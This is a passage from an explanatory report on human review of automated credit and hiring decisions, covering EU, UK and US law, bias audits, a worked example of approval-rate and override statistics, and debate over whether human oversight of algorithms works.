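The position in Europe is similar. In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), the CJEU held that a rejected job applicant who met the requirements was not entitled to know whether the employer had hired someone else, although a refusal to give any information could help the applicant establish a case of discrimination. Candidates rejected by a solely automated process have stronger rights, including a right to the explanation the court described in *Dun & Bradstreet*. The AI Act also gives candidates a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the main elements of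 that decision. Because of the postponement, candidates probably cannot make much use of this right before December 2027.

As a result, an employer that rejects candidates by software must explain the decisions, but one that gives each file a proper human review may not have to, even though the review is better for the candidate. Candidates in the UK and EU can still ask for the personal data the employer holds about them, which may include the reviewer's notes. An employer that wrongly believes its managers are meaningfully involved may give candidates neither a proper review nor an explanation.

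### Three cases at different stages

In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000. The company's software had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit ratings, without human involvement. When the customers asked for the reasons, the company did not give the explanation the law required. The fine was for the missing explanations, so it does not establish that automatic refusals are unlawful in themselves. The authority reduced the fine because the company cooperated and improved its processes.

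In July 2025 Earnest, a student loan company, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the attorney general of Massachusetts. She alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for unfair effects on groups of applicants, had trained a model on arbitrary human decisions, and had given some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons. No court decided whether the allegations were true, but they show other lenders what one state regards as a breach. They also cast doubt on whether human judgement makes a process safe, since the state objected partly to what the model had learned from people.

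The allegations in *Mobley v. Workday* have not yet been proved. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software, and all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. He argues that the software discriminated by race, age and disability.

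Workday says that its customers control their own hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed Mobley v. Workday to continue because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated the rejection of candidates to Workday's software, which would make Workday their agent. In May 2025 she preliminarily allowed the age claims to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Neither ruling found that the software had discriminated. In May 2026 Tech Times still described the case as a pending threat to the secrecy of Workday customers' hiring practices.

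If the case reaches trial, evidence that an employer's recruiters read the applications would weaken the claim that the software rejected them. But the same evidence might make the employer's own staff responsible for any discrimination.

### When a false reason breaks the law

A fabricated reason is most clearly unlawful in a US credit denial notice. If a reviewer writes "insufficient income" and income was not a principal reason, the notice violates Regulation B, even if the reviewer believed it was. The regulation excuses only inadvertent mechanical, electronic or clerical errors that happened despite reasonable procedures to prevent them. That might cover a typing mistake, but it would not cover a confident guess.

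A reason given only in conversation is harder to classify. Suppose the lender sends an accurate notice, but an employee tells the customer by phone that the rejection was due to a new income threshold. The written notice may satisfy Regulation B, but the call could still be a deceptive practice under federal or state consumer law if it misled the customer about something important, such as whether to apply again.

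The German consultant who blamed inflation raises the same difficulty under EU law. Consultants there could not change the tool's decision, so it was probably solely automated. If a customer asked the bank under Article 15 to explain the logic and was told about inflation, the bank would have failed to explain how the tool actually used the customer's data. A spoken remark might not count as a formal answer to such a request, but the GDPR's general duty of transparency and the rules against misleading consumers could still apply. Mayer and colleagues did not investigate whether any law was broken. From 20 November 2026, a German customer who asks for an explanation under the Consumer Credit Directive has stronger grounds for objecting to an invented one.

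Employers often break no law merely by giving a false reason for a rejection, but the false reason can become evidence of discrimination. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that a jury may infer discrimination from proof that the employer's explanation was false, together with the basic facts that support the claim, though it may also decide that the employer lied for some other reason. A recruiter who invents a gap in a CV to explain a rejection that nobody examined could therefore help the candidate win a discrimination case, even if the recruiter only wanted to avoid saying that software had rejected the candidate.

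Invented notes cause a further problem under the UK's test. If a manager only glances at the red candidates but writes a reason for each one, the file will falsely show meaningful human involvement. Because of these notes, the employer will then withhold the information and the right to challenge that it owes those candidates.

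## Testing the whole decision process for fairness

A lender can test its model for bias by running a year's applications through it and comparing the results for different groups. But applicants care about the final decision, which also depends on who typed in their data, whether someone reopened their rejection and how the reviewer judged the application. The process can therefore be unfair even if the model is fair, and reviewers can undo some of the harm a biased model does.

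Studies of public services have found that reviewers can reduce racial disparities or add to them. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm scores reports of child neglect and staff decide which ones to investigate. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), calculated that following the algorithm alone would have left a 20% gap between Black and white children in how often the county investigated. The staff's actual decisions left a gap of 9%. Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that Kentucky judges overrode a recommendation of release without cash bail more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Testing either algorithm alone would not have shown how human decisions changed these disparities.

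New York City has required independent bias audits of some automated hiring tools since 2023. The auditor compares the tool's results for different groups, but the law does not require comparing who is finally hired.

### What invented reasons do to the file

An auditor who checks a process for discrimination usually doesn't meet the applicants and has to rely on the file. Suppose a model takes points off for living in neighbourhoods where most of group B live. The staff cannot see this, so they write "income too low" on the rejections. The auditor compares the applicants with that note, finds that the lender rejected all of them, and concludes that it treats low earners from both groups alike. The lender may then relax its income rule and leave the neighbourhood penalty in place.

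Checking the note against a payslip will not expose the problem if the applicant's income really is low. The auditor has to find out whether income affected the decision. Adjusting the statistics for stated reasons, as if they were facts about the applicants, can hide a real gap between groups.

*Explaining Decisions Made With AI* (Leslie and Briggs, 2021) is a workbook on recruitment tools, based on guidance from the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute. It advises organisations to explain how and why a person who used an AI output reached a judgement, and to be able to show whether they treated an individual equitably. An employer cannot reliably do either if its recruiters invent reasons for their decisions.

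### Group measures and a worked example

The approval-rate ratio is one group's approval rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule in United States hiring guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of an adverse effect (National Law Review, *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, 2026). The ratio does not account for applicants' qualifications.

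A second measure, the share of each group's qualified applicants who get approved, does. The third, the override rate by group, is the share of each group's reviewed outputs that reviewers change. When they review only rejections, this is the share of the model's rejections of that group's applicants that they overturn.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 600 are qualified. In A, the model approves 540 qualified and 80 unqualified applicants. In B, it approves 420 and 40. The ratio is

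$$\frac{460/1000}{620/1000}=0.74$$

The model wrongly rejects 60 qualified applicants in group A and 180 in group B, and correctly rejects 320 unqualified applicants in A and 360 in B. Reviewers examine only these rejections. In both groups they mistakenly overturn 5% of the correct ones, which adds 16 approvals in A and 18 in B. The table shows the results if reviewers reverse 50% of the wrongful rejections in both groups, and if they instead reverse 60% in A and 20% in B.

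| Result | Model alone | Half reversed in each group | 60% reversed in A, 20% in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in A | 620 | 666 | 672 |
| Approved in B | 460 | 568 | 514 |
| Approval-rate ratio | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Qualified applicants approved, A | 90% | 95% | 96% |
| Qualified applicants approved, B | 70% | 85% | 76% |
| Rejections overturned, A | – | 46 of 380 (12%) | 52 of 380 (14%) |
| Rejections overturned, B | – | 108 of 540 (20%) | 54 of 540 (10%) |
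| Unqualified applicants approved, A | 20% | 24% | 24% |
| Unqualified applicants approved, B | 10% | 14.5% | 14.5% |

When reviewers reverse half the wrongful rejections in each group, the process passes the four-fifths rule, although the model alone would fail it. The gap between the groups' approval rates for qualified applicants also shrinks from 20 percentage points to 10. But 90 qualified applicants in group B are still rejected, compared with 30 in group A.

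If reviewers reverse 60% of the AI's rejections of qualified applicants in group A and 20% in group B, they approve 36 qualified applicants in each group. The AI had rejected three times as many qualified applicants in B, so the 20-point gap between the groups remains. A manager who counts overrides will see 52 in A and 54 in B and may conclude that the reviewers treat both groups alike.

Override rates can also make fair reviewers look biased. Reviewers who reverse half the wrongful rejections in each group overturn 20% of group B's rejections but only 12% of group A's. An auditor who expected equal rates might accuse them of favouring B, even though they are equally good at finding the model's mistakes in both groups.

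The approval-rate ratio can mislead too. Reviewers could raise the model's ratio to 0.80 by approving 36 unqualified applicants in B, without approving any qualified applicants the model had rejected. And if only 400 of B's applicants were qualified, a process that approved 90% of qualified and 10% of unqualified applicants in both groups would have a ratio of 0.72. A low ratio is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether equally qualified people were treated differently.

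Reviewing only the rejections also leaves the model's mistaken approvals in place, and these favor A. The model approves 20% of unqualified applicants in A, compared with 10% in B.

### When nobody knows who is qualified

Real reviewers do not know which applicants are qualified. An organisation first has to define "qualified", for example as making every loan payment for a year, and then find evidence of which applicants probably meet that definition.

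The easiest evidence to get is how approved borrowers repay. In the example, 13% of the applicants the model approved in A were unqualified, compared with 9% in B. If A's borrowers default more often, the lender may have held B to a higher standard. But average default rates can also differ when the standard is the same, because one group may have more applicants far above the cut-off. Comparing only borrowers who narrowly passed reduces this problem but leaves fewer cases.

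A lender can also approve a random sample of rejected applicants from each group. Suppose it approves one in ten of the applicants the model rejected, 38 in group A and 54 in group B, and 6 of those in A and 18 of those in B repay. It would estimate that 16% of the rejections in A and 33% in B were wrongful. Because the samples are so small, this difference is barely distinguishable from chance, and the lender has made 68 bad loans to find it. Larger samples would give a clearer result but cost more.

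Some rejected applicants borrow elsewhere, and a credit bureau may have a record of how they repaid. Using these records costs less than making risky loans, but it leaves out people who found no other lender. The records can also be misleading if the other loan was smaller or had a higher interest rate.

If a bank assigns files to reviewers at random, it can compare strict reviewers with lenient ones. Both receive similar applicants, so repayment on the lenient reviewers' extra loans indicates how some of the applicants rejected by strict reviewers would have repaid. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used differences between judges in this way in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail. The method cannot show how applicants whom even the most lenient reviewer rejects would have repaid.

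Employers have less evidence to use. They can give a random sample of rejected candidates a skills test, or ask experienced staff to judge the applications again without seeing the names, the score or the first decision. However, these staff may share the original reviewers' prejudices, and a skills test covers only part of a job.

### Liability for unequal effects in the United States

In American law, a neutral practice has a disparate impact when it disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended the harm. Federal agencies have largely stopped treating this as unlawful, but other parties can still bring some claims.

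For loans, the change came on 22 April 2026, when the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (*12 CFR Part 1002*). The test had been in the regulation since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, published by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change.

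The amended rule took effect on 21 July. Two fair-housing and community groups and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, had sued in Washington in May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. Both companies sell fair-lending analysis, so they also have a commercial interest in the outcome. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026) reports that written arguments run until 12 January 2027.

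The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed a second suit on 29 October, according to a press release from their lawyers, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). On 12 November, *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law* (Perera, 2026) reported that the CFPB had urged the Washington court to uphold the rule, arguing that the challenge there was mostly a policy disagreement.

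Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The change matters most for credit cards, car finance and personal loans, and state laws remain in force, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). A credit card company with a ratio of 0.74 would therefore not break Regulation B by that fact alone, but it might break a state law.

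Intentional discrimination is still illegal everywhere. If reviewers reversed 60% of wrongful rejections in group A and 20% in group B because of the applicants' race, the lender could be liable even under the CFPB's new rule. A test of the model alone would not find this discrimination, because the reviewers caused it.

For jobs, Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, so an agency cannot repeal it. But the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has stopped pursuing it. In September 2025 it ordered staff to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact and tell the complainants they could sue on their own, as National Law Review reported. The law firm Seyfarth expects in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) that this will leave challenges to hiring technology to private litigants.

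In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional. The office said an employer should only have to show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and the person suing should have to prove that a specific practice caused the disparity, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026). National Law Review's *The Death of Disparate Impact* (2026) notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC, so courts do not have to agree.

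On 16 October 2026 the EEOC sent the White House a final rule withdrawing most of its Uniform Guidelines on hiring tests, the source of the four-fifths rule. It planned to issue the rule in November, to take effect in January 2027. According to National Law Review, employers would still have to show that any procedure with a disparate impact is job-related and necessary for the business. New Jersey and Illinois also have rules on discriminatory effects from hiring software.

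An employer should measure each stage as well as the final result. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates passed a written test at about 68% of the white rate, but the state then promoted a larger share of its Black candidates than of its white ones. The Supreme Court held that the better final result was no defence against a claim by those who had failed the test. By the same logic, an employer whose software produces a ratio of 0.74 may not be protected if reviewers raise the overall ratio to 0.85. However, Title VII lets a court treat the process as a single practice if its parts can't be separated, so records of what the model and the reviewers each did can affect whether the parties argue about one stage or the whole process.

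All of these measures require knowing which group each applicant belongs to. Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race or sex outside mortgages, so they often estimate race from surnames and addresses. Errors in those estimates can make a real gap between groups harder to detect. Employers have had to keep such data, but the EEOC has proposed dropping that requirement.

### Judging before seeing the output

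A reviewer who has not seen the model's rejection cannot simply agree with it. An organisation can therefore hide the model's output until the reviewer has recorded a decision, then show the output and let the reviewer change that decision and give a reason.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested whether changing how people receive an AI's suggestions makes them less likely to follow wrong ones. They asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it. Taken together, these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately received a suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoyed hard thinking benefited most. An employer may find that the recruiters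 who most need such a procedure dislike it and benefit least from it.

A study of 19 veterinary radiologists, *Who Goes First?* (2022) by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, was less encouraging. Radiologists who recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They did not take longer, which removes one common objection to recording a diagnosis first.

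Judging before seeing the AI's advice therefore seems to make people more independent, but not necessarily better at telling good advice from bad. It could also preserve a reviewer's own bias. The German professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment stated their preferences before seeing the AI's, and they still favoured German applicants when the AI ignored nationality. Neither study of judging first involved loans or jobs, so a lender should test the change on a small scale before requiring it of everyone.

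### Planted cases and sampled approvals

Planted cases let an organisation check a reviewer's decisions against known answers. Airports use a similar method, adding images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. Planted cases are useful when faults are rare, because people tend to miss rare targets more often. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In a later experiment, people missed fewer targets after short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback.

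For a fairness test, the planted files should come in pairs that differ only in a signal of the applicant's group, such as a name. Each reviewer should see only one file from each pair, or the test will be obvious. If reviewers really reverse 60% of wrongful rejections in group A and 20% in group B, about 23 planted files per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If the true rates are 60% and 50%, the test would need nearly 390 files per group. A bank could plant that many across a department, but hardly for a single reviewer.

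Planted cases also take up working time, and staff may recognise them and be careful only with those. Someone must remove them before they reach a customer or a credit bureau. The cases test only for mistakes their designer thought of.

Reviewing a sample of approvals would reveal the model's leniency towards A. Suppose reviewers in the example have reversed half the wrongful rejections in each group and now also examine everything the model approved. They catch half the wrongful approvals and mistakenly cancel 5% of the correct ones. Approvals fall to 599 in A and 527 in B, and the ratio between them rises to 0.88. The gap between the groups in the share of unqualified applicants approved shrinks from 9.5 percentage points to 4.5.

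To achieve this, the reviewers have opened another 1,080 files and taken approval away from 48 qualified people, 27 of them in A. A lender can limit the harm by using a random sample to find faults in the model instead of cancelling individual loans. The case for sampling is based on arithmetic and the known faults of one-sided review, not on a trial comparing the two.

### Checking reasons and data changes against records

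An auditor can look for fabricated reasons by comparing the model's record with what staff told the same applicant. The check could run as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of rejections from each group.
2. Retrieve the factors that the system recorded at the time, the reviewer's note, and the letter or a recording of the call.
3. Mark each stated reason as matching the record, conflicting with it or too vague to check.
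4. For decisions the model made, change the stated factor and rerun the case to see whether the score moves.
5. Compare the results for the groups.

A conflict between the stated reason and the model's record can arise without anyone inventing a reason. A reviewer with real authority may have rejected the applicant because of a fact the model did not use. The auditor should look for that fact in the papers the reviewer opened. The model's record may also be wrong, since explanation software can give different reasons when run twice. In January 2025 the CFPB reported that its examiners had told credit card lenders to test the methods that chose the reasons in their refusal letters. An auditor should test those methods before using the same reasons to judge the staff.

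Once reviewers know about the check, their safest option is to write whatever the system displays. The match rate will then rise even if they have stopped examining applications, so the organisation should read it alongside the results of planted cases.

Data changes need a separate log with the old and new values, the time, the employee and the document that justifies the change. Berg and colleagues could detect manipulation only because one of the bank's systems had kept every attempt.

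Such a log also helps auditors check fairness between groups. Suppose two customers each earn €2,000 and the software rejects both. The officer likes the customer from group A and re-enters the income as €2,200, and the software approves the loan. An auditor who sees only the final data will find that the approved customer earned more. The model treated both records consistently, and the officer's favouritism now looks like a difference in income. An auditor with the full log can compare how often officers retry rejected applications from each group and how often a document supports the change.

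The log will not reveal fraud by an officer who knows the cut-off and enters a false income at the first attempt. It also puts honest staff under closer monitoring. If managers treat every change as suspicious, staff may stop correcting real mistakes, which would hurt the customers re-checks are supposed to help.

### Letting the system abstain

A system can also make no recommendation when it has too little evidence, and pass the case to a person. German lenders do something similar with yellow signals. The idea is attractive in hiring because software can easily treat an incomplete answer as a bad one.

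Alsayed wrote this distinction into the rules of his interview system. The system recommended rejecting an applicant only if there was quoted evidence of poor practice on at least one of three criteria, recommended advancing an applicant only if there was quoted evidence of competence on all three, and deferred all other cases.

Deferred cases take up staff time. The version with the added style check deferred about 15% of the test answers, and plain scoring deferred 29%. At those rates, an employer that spent ten minutes on each deferred case would need about 247 hours per 10,000 applicants with the first system and 478 with the second. Plain scoring had fewer disagreements with the reference answers, but a system can lower its error rate just by deferring more cases, so the employer has to compare both error and deferral rates.

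The test provides little information about whether the system can recognise thin evidence. Alsayed designed a third of the 216 test answers to contain too little evidence to judge, but the version with the style check deferred only 32. Since its decisions differed from the reference answers only seven times, the reference for many of the thin answers must also have been a clear pass or failure.

Letting a model abstain when it is unsure can make a decision process less fair. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Erik Jones, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) found that abstention improved the average accuracy of image and language models but could widen the gaps between groups. Accuracy even fell for some groups, because the models were confidently wrong about them. An employer should therefore compare how often the system defers applications from each group to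 reviewers, how long those applicants wait, and what the reviewers decide. Even a careful review comes too late if candidates from another group have already filled the interviews.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who ran the loan experiments with Yiling Chen, doubts that better procedures for reviewers can solve the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms.

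In his view, the evidence suggests that people mostly cannot do what these policies require of them, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes and correcting its bias. He argues that the promise of oversight still reassures the public and lets officials adopt algorithms that would otherwise look too risky. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the employee who was supposed to catch it instead of on those who chose or built the system.

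Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to present evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. He wrote about governments, and a bank's customers have no vote on its software, so a regulator would probably have to review and approve a bank's plan instead.

New York's law offers some support for his worry in hiring. It covers only tools that have enough influence on the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had decided that it didn't apply to them. An employer could decide this on the grounds that a recruiter makes the final choice, even if the recruiter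 does very little.

Some evidence counts against the first step of Green's argument. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that when a technical fault gave Allegheny County's staff some wrong risk scores, they were less likely to follow those scores than the correct ones. These workers had the authority to depart from the algorithm and information from the phone calls that it lacked. A recruiter who sees only the software's summary doesn't have that kind of extra information.

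Others accept much of Green's evidence but think it supports better rules rather than less reliance on people. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that oversight can work if the person has the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. The German consultants who only relayed decisions lacked that power, and officers paid by loan volume had an incentive that could conflict with the right intentions.

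Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price reply differently in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They argue that a reviewer who doesn't improve accuracy may still be worth having to hear applicants out, slow the process down or take responsibility. But they also want lawmakers to specify the reviewer's purpose, since an employee hired to treat people courteously may be badly placed to find discrimination.

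These replies weaken Green's general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but his point about the burden of proof largely stands. In the two-group example, reviewers open 920 rejected files and raise the ratio to 0.85, which could persuade a manager that the process is now fair. After this review, 85% of B's qualified applicants are approved. A corrected model that approved 90% of qualified applicants in both groups would do better even before any review. A lender that can correct its model therefore has little reason to rely on reviewers instead.
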